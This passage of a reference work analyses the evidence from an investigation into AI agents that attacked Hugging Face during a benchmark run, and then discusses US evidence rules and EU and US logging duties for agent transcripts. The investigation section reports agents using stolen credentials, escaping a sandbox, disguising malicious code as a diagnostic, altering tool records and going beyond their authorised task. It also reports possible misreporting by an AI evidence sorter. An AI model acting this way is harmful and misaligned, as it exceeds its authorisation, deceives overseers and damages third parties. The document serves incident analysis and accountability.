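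The investigators also suspected GPT-5.6 Sol of bias, because it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as a temporary diagnostic. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader's review suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues warn that their examples may therefore make the agents look less deceptive, or better coordinated, than they were.

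The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the evidence, but it had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Its involvement is a reason to doubt its sorting, and the investigators accept that they could not rule out deliberate misreporting. They noticed none, but doubt that they would have detected it. A second reading by a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, though confidentiality might have prevented such a check.

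Some conclusions rest on much less than the full set. The finding that agents knew the attack was outside their task comes from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts from the early selection. It is still fairly safe to say that many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, because the quotations are explicit. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The sample is too small to estimate how common such statements were.

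### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think that most agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, since many had already concluded that their task was impossible. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It judged the scorer to be the primary motive for about 60 and solutions or runs for about 30. Because most agents had both interests, the choice of a primary motive depends on the reader's judgement, which Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check.

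Both accounts rely on written reasoning, whose faithfulness nobody outside OpenAI can test. The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI has since encrypted and restricted access to, so they could not replay runs with changed facts. OpenAI also redacted details of how it trained the model, leaving most of an assessor's questions about the conditions under which the reasoning was written unanswered. The model reasoned frankly about cheating, which is mildly reassuring because an agent writing for an inspector would probably have left that out.

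The agents' behaviour gives better support to part of the explanation. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One would expect this pattern if impossible tasks drove agents to look for help, and this evidence doesn't depend on the agents' stated reasons.

### Hugging Face's own evidence

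Hugging Face detected the intrusion before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside account. These matches are strong evidence that the two companies' records concern the same attack, since neither company controlled the other's systems.

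Hugging Face later published a technical timeline. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the timeline's daily action counts, which total about 17,600.

| Date | Actions that Hugging Face reconstructed |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Actions peaked on 11 July, with 44% of the total, the same day that messages on the agents' board peaked. The fall over the next two days also fits, because a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July. The figure for 9 July fits less well, because agents did not find working credentials until 10 July. Hugging Face labels the activity on 9 July as escaping a sandbox and setting up remote control. This may have happened on a rented server that agents had taken over as a base. If so, the figure does not measure entry into Hugging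 Face's own systems.

Fortune (2026) reports from the same timeline that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the total measures effort more than damage. The companies' figures also differ in places. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. The investigators may have described only the first credentials the agent tried.

Hugging Face's evidence can confirm that actions took place and when. It shows little about the agents' reasons or anything that happened inside OpenAI, and nearly all the evidence on those matters comes from OpenAI.

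### How independent the investigators were

Critics argue that the investigation was not truly independent. METR and Redwood Research depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and for free computing, so they have a reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI gets good publicity from an outside inquiry while deciding what the inquiry may cover and publish. These critics mostly praise the investigators' work and object to OpenAI's conditions.

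The conditions were substantial. OpenAI set the dates and requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and prevention plans. In an earlier arrangement of this kind, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication.

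METR says that it took no payment, though it accepted the computing credit, and that it disclosed the terms. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They also think that early access for outsiders is valuable and that OpenAI was forthcoming.

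The history of the datasets supports both sides. On 3 August the investigators proposed collecting a broader set of records, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option because gathering the rest would take too long. In their next draft, the investigators warned that the 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then collected the larger set. The investigators were outsiders who could not compel disclosure, and they obtained much better evidence only because OpenAI agreed.

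The investigators published the altered tool records, which OpenAI's report plays down, and a different view of the agents' motive, so their findings don't look like those of a captive reviewer. The critics' concern applies more to omissions and tone, which a reader cannot measure. It also applies to the facts that rest on OpenAI's attestation, because those remain unverified even if the investigators acted in good faith.

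The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and subject the most serious to deeper investigation. An investigator with a right to the records would depend less on the company's goodwill, particularly if someone outside the company already held checkpoints of its logs.

### Rating the records

The ratings below are this reference's judgement and do not come from any of the investigators. They apply to 7–13 July only.

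| Criterion | Transcripts | Copy of the message board | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Good | Fair | OpenAI identified each transcript's model; names on the board were open to impersonation, but tracing usually confirmed them |
| Provenance and custody | Fair | Weak | The final search rule was clear, but OpenAI was the sole custodian; it copied the board a week late from a system that agents had controlled |
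| Completeness | Good | Good | The search found 93 of 100 actions; some endings and reset periods are missing, and agents also used other channels |
| Integrity after creation | Fair | Fair | The investigators found no successful later edits, but had no outside checkpoint |
| Reliability of recorded actions | Fair | Good | Agents altered tool results in at least 7% of transcripts; a message on the board is itself the result of an action |
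| Accuracy of times | Fair | Good | The investigators had to estimate the times of actions in transcripts, whereas entries on the board had their own |
| Faithfulness of stated reasons | Untested | Untested | Nobody outside OpenAI could replay the research model |
| Usability | Weak | Weak | The volume and clipped language forced the investigators to rely on error-prone AI readers |

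## Using traces as legal evidence and keeping them as the law requires

A judge has to decide whether a jury may see a record at all, while an assessor can rate it as good, fair or weak. In US federal courts, whoever offers a document must show that it is authentic. If it contains people's statements, the rule against hearsay may also exclude it. If the judge admits the document, the jury decides how far to believe it.

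### A disputed payment

In another invented example, the clinic lets its agent pay bills. In March the agent pays $18,400 for a dental chair that never arrives, and the clinic sues the supplier for fraud. It has to prove that the supplier made a false statement and that the clinic relied on this statement when it paid. A false delivery note came with the invoice, and the agent's transcript contains this reasoning:

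> The delivery note shows that the chair arrived on 3 March, so the invoice is due.

The supplier obtains the whole transcript and finds an instruction in the clinic's notes file for the agent to pay this supplier as soon as an invoice arrives. If that instruction caused the payment, the delivery note made no difference and the clinic may lose the case.

### Authenticating the transcript

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the file is what the clinic claims. Testimony from the employee who exported it might be enough. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the clinic could instead describe the system that produced the file and show that it gives accurate results.

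Rule 902 allows written certificates in place of a live witness if the clinic first gives the supplier notice and a chance to inspect the records. Three kinds of certificate are useful for a transcript.

| Rule | What the certificate covers | Use in the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | The organisation made and kept the record as a routine part of its work | The clinic logs every run and consults the logs |
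| 902(13) | An electronic system generated the record and produces accurate results | How the harness obtains and writes tool results |
| 902(14) | A copy is identical to the stored data, usually because the hashes match | The exhibit is the same as the file on the server |

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, points out that a Rule 902(13) certificate addresses authenticity but does not assure reliability. Duranti made the same point about sealed e-mails. Rule 901(b)(9) mixes authenticity with reliability by requiring an accurate result, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what would follow from repealing it. The committee's reporter warned in a memo that repeal could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence.

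The supplier might claim that the clinic used AI to fabricate the reasoning. The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for such claims. Under the draft, the supplier would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The clinic would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The committee is holding the draft in reserve because courts have met few deepfakes. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a challenge of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

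The draft covers fabricated text as well as video, but only if generative AI fabricated it. If the office manager had typed the sentence about the delivery note into the file, the lower standard would still apply, although the forgery would be just as serious.

### Whether machine-generated text is hearsay

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof that what it asserts is true. The rules of evidence define a statement as a person's assertion, so a machine's output is normally not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker and coordinates that Google Earth had automatically added to an image were not hearsay, but that a label typed by a person would have been.

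A transcript contains both machine-generated and human-written text. The harness generated the tool log and the model generated the reasoning, while people wrote the manager's instructions, the notes file and the supplier's invoice. A party who offers a human statement to prove that it is true needs a separate ground for admitting it. The delivery note needs no such ground, because the clinic offers it as a false statement that influenced the payment.

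The clinic could use the business-records exception in Rule 803(6) for its own staff's entries. The exception covers a record made at or near the time by someone with knowledge, or from information that person supplied. Making such records must be a regular practice of the business, and the opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the source or method is untrustworthy. These conditions closely resemble Duranti's grounds for relying on a record. They suit a stock ledger much better than a chain of thought, which no person with knowledge composed. But the clinic doesn't need the exception for the model's sentence as long as courts treat machine output as outside the hearsay rule.

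The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, some of which courts could still admit under the framework they already apply to people's statements.

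Under that proposal, the clinic might turn to Rule 803(3), which admits a person's statement about their motive or intention at the time they made the statement. The usual justification is that people know their current state of mind and have had little time to invent a different one. In experiments, models' written reasons have often omitted causes of their answers, so this justification doesn't apply to the sentence about the delivery note.

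### The stalled Rule 707

The committee proposes holding some AI output to the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony. It published this proposal as Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and revised the draft in May 2026. The legal news service Law360 reported the original wording.

| | Published version, 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence", except output from basic scientific instruments | A "product of artificial intelligence" |
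| When it applies | No expert presents the evidence, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave it as testimony | The same |
| Reliability test | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same requirements, written into the rule: helpfulness, sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application |
| Need for an expert | Not specified | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
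| Notice to the other side | Not specified | Required |

Neither version is in force. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert. After the revision, the committee decided to consult technology experts before publishing the rule again. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting, also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were slowly moving toward shelving the judiciary's AI rules.

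If a court did apply the revised draft, the rule would probably not cover the clinic's tool log, because a person needs no expertise to report that a payment went through. It would arguably cover the reasoning, because the clinic wants to use the sentence to explain what caused the model's output, and a human witness on that subject would normally have to be an expert.

In its note on the draft, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether its output can be reproduced or audited. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown it to be reliable. Validation studies showing that the system has a low error rate could overcome that problem. For a chain of thought, a relevant study would have to measure how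 often the model's stated reasons match the causes of its behaviour on similar tasks, not just whether it pays invoices correctly.

### What each piece of evidence would prove

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certified hash | The exhibit matches the file that the clinic copied in June | Whether anyone altered the file between March and June |
| Custodian's statement | The harness wrote the log automatically, and only certain people could edit it | Whether the harness worked properly in this run, unless the custodian checked |
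| Bank's record | $18,400 reached the supplier on 5 March | What led the agent to pay |
| Reasoning text | The transcript cites the delivery note just before the payment | Whether the note affected the decision |

A hash chain with a checkpoint held outside the clinic since March could fill the gap in the first row. For the last row, an expert could replay the run 20 times with the delivery note and 20 times without it.

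If the agent pays in 19 runs with the note and 18 without, the note made almost no difference, whatever is written in the reasoning. If it pays in 19 runs with the note and two without, the chance that the note caused the original payment is 17/19, or about nine in ten, by the calculation used earlier for the deleted folder. This is well above the civil standard of more likely than not. The court would still have to decide the legal question of whether a company can rely on a document that only its software has read.

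### Disputes over chat logs in 2025 and 2026

Courts have dealt with several disputes over AI logs, mostly about who had to keep or hand over chats. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI in Manhattan, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order stopped requiring OpenAI to keep new chats that September.

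In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that did not reproduce any articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, and OpenAI's proposed search would have left them out. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack similarly missed most of the relevant activity.

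The selection of excerpts was also an issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in a California court in August 2025 and quoted from his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that the excerpts needed more context and filed the transcripts under seal. A word-for-word excerpt can still mislead, so a court may need the surrounding conversation even if nobody disputes the quotation.

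In February 2026, two courts reached different results on whether people could withhold their chatbot conversations from the opposing side. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT, because it counted as protected preparation for the lawsuit. The clinic should therefore not assume that an internal conversation with a chatbot about the missing chair will stay private.

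None of these disputes required a court to decide whether a model's reasoning explained its behaviour. A witness quoted in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) found no case in which a party had tried to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert, so there is little precedent for the clinic's sentence about the delivery note.

A party in a US federal case must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. If the clinic normally deletes transcripts after three months, it has to suspend that rule for the transcript of the payment to the supplier. If it loses the transcript through carelessness, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the supplier's case. The judge must find that the clinic meant to deprive the supplier of the transcript before telling the jury to assume that its contents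 were unfavourable to the clinic. Keeping the clinic's file is not enough if the reasoning exists only as an encrypted block, so the lawyers may also need to send the model's provider a preservation request or a subpoena.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The duty to keep traces in litigation begins with a particular dispute, but the European Union's AI Act imposes a general duty for high-risk systems. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee it in use.

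Article 19 requires the provider, the company responsible for the system, to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

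The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* sets out the new dates. All three articles belong to the part of the Act that the amendment postponed:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts.

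The August 2026 date in Sharif's logging draft is therefore out of date.

Most office agents will fall outside these duties, because clearing a disk or paying a dental supplier is not a listed high-risk use. Annex III includes emergency triage of patients, but managing the clinic's ordinary waiting list probably doesn't qualify.

Article 12 does not mention reasoning text, even for high-risk systems. Its most detailed requirements concern remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Logs for these systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. They do not have to record the system's reasons for declaring a match.

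A provider could plausibly comply with a log of inputs, actions and results. A regulator could argue that an agent's reasoning is also relevant to identifying risks, but the law's wording does not settle whether it must be logged. If a system writes its reasoning to an automatic log, the six-month minimum for keeping logs probably covers that text too. There is still a gap, because the duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control. A company that builds a triage product on another developer's model may receive only summaries of the model's reasoning, so it cannot keep the original even if it wants to.

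### Incident reports in California and New York

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation must follow.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both deadlines leave little time to check whether the records are complete.

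Incidents under the California law include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A chain of thought could be the best evidence of such deception, yet the law doesn't require the developer to save it. Developers that redact their published safety documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule doesn't cover the transcripts behind those documents. A developer could therefore file an accurate report on time and then delete the transcripts, unless it expects a lawsuit, in which case it must preserve them.

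### Accountability when nobody can read the reasons

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable if that makes it harder to scrutinize. They start from the attack on Hugging Face and several similar incidents. OpenAI agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

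A lack of readable reasoning could obstruct a legal inquiry into incidents like these. An agent that breaks into a server may have followed its instructions, misunderstood them, obeyed a malicious message it found online, or ignored a limit it had recognised. The commands could look the same in every case, but responsibility might fall on the user, the developer or the person who planted the message. Readable reasoning can help investigators distinguish these explanations. Without it, the developer may benefit from a gap in the evidence that its own choice of architecture or training created.

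A serious objection is that the law can hold a company responsible without knowing why its system acted. Courts cannot inspect a human defendant's thoughts, so they infer intention from conduct and circumstances. An employer can be liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. A tiger's owner has to pay for the injuries the tiger causes, regardless of why it acted. Legislators could impose similar liability on AI companies. Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to make the companies answer for their systems' conduct in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

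Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and how much damage they caused, but not whether they were looking for solutions or for information about the scorer. Strict liability would also give developers a financial reason to avoid models they could not supervise, because they would have to pay even for harm they had failed to foresee.

The objection is convincing when the aim is to compensate a victim, but weaker when several companies dispute who should pay or when punishment depends on knowledge or intent. Even in those cases, what matters most is usually what people knew, and a court can look for evidence of that in employees' e-mails, test results and earlier incident reports. A developer can therefore be held accountable even if its model is unreadable, though the cause may be harder to find and a repeat harder to prevent. Strict liability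 still requires proof of which system acted and what it did, so developers would need reliable tool logs even if courts stopped using the chain of thought as evidence.
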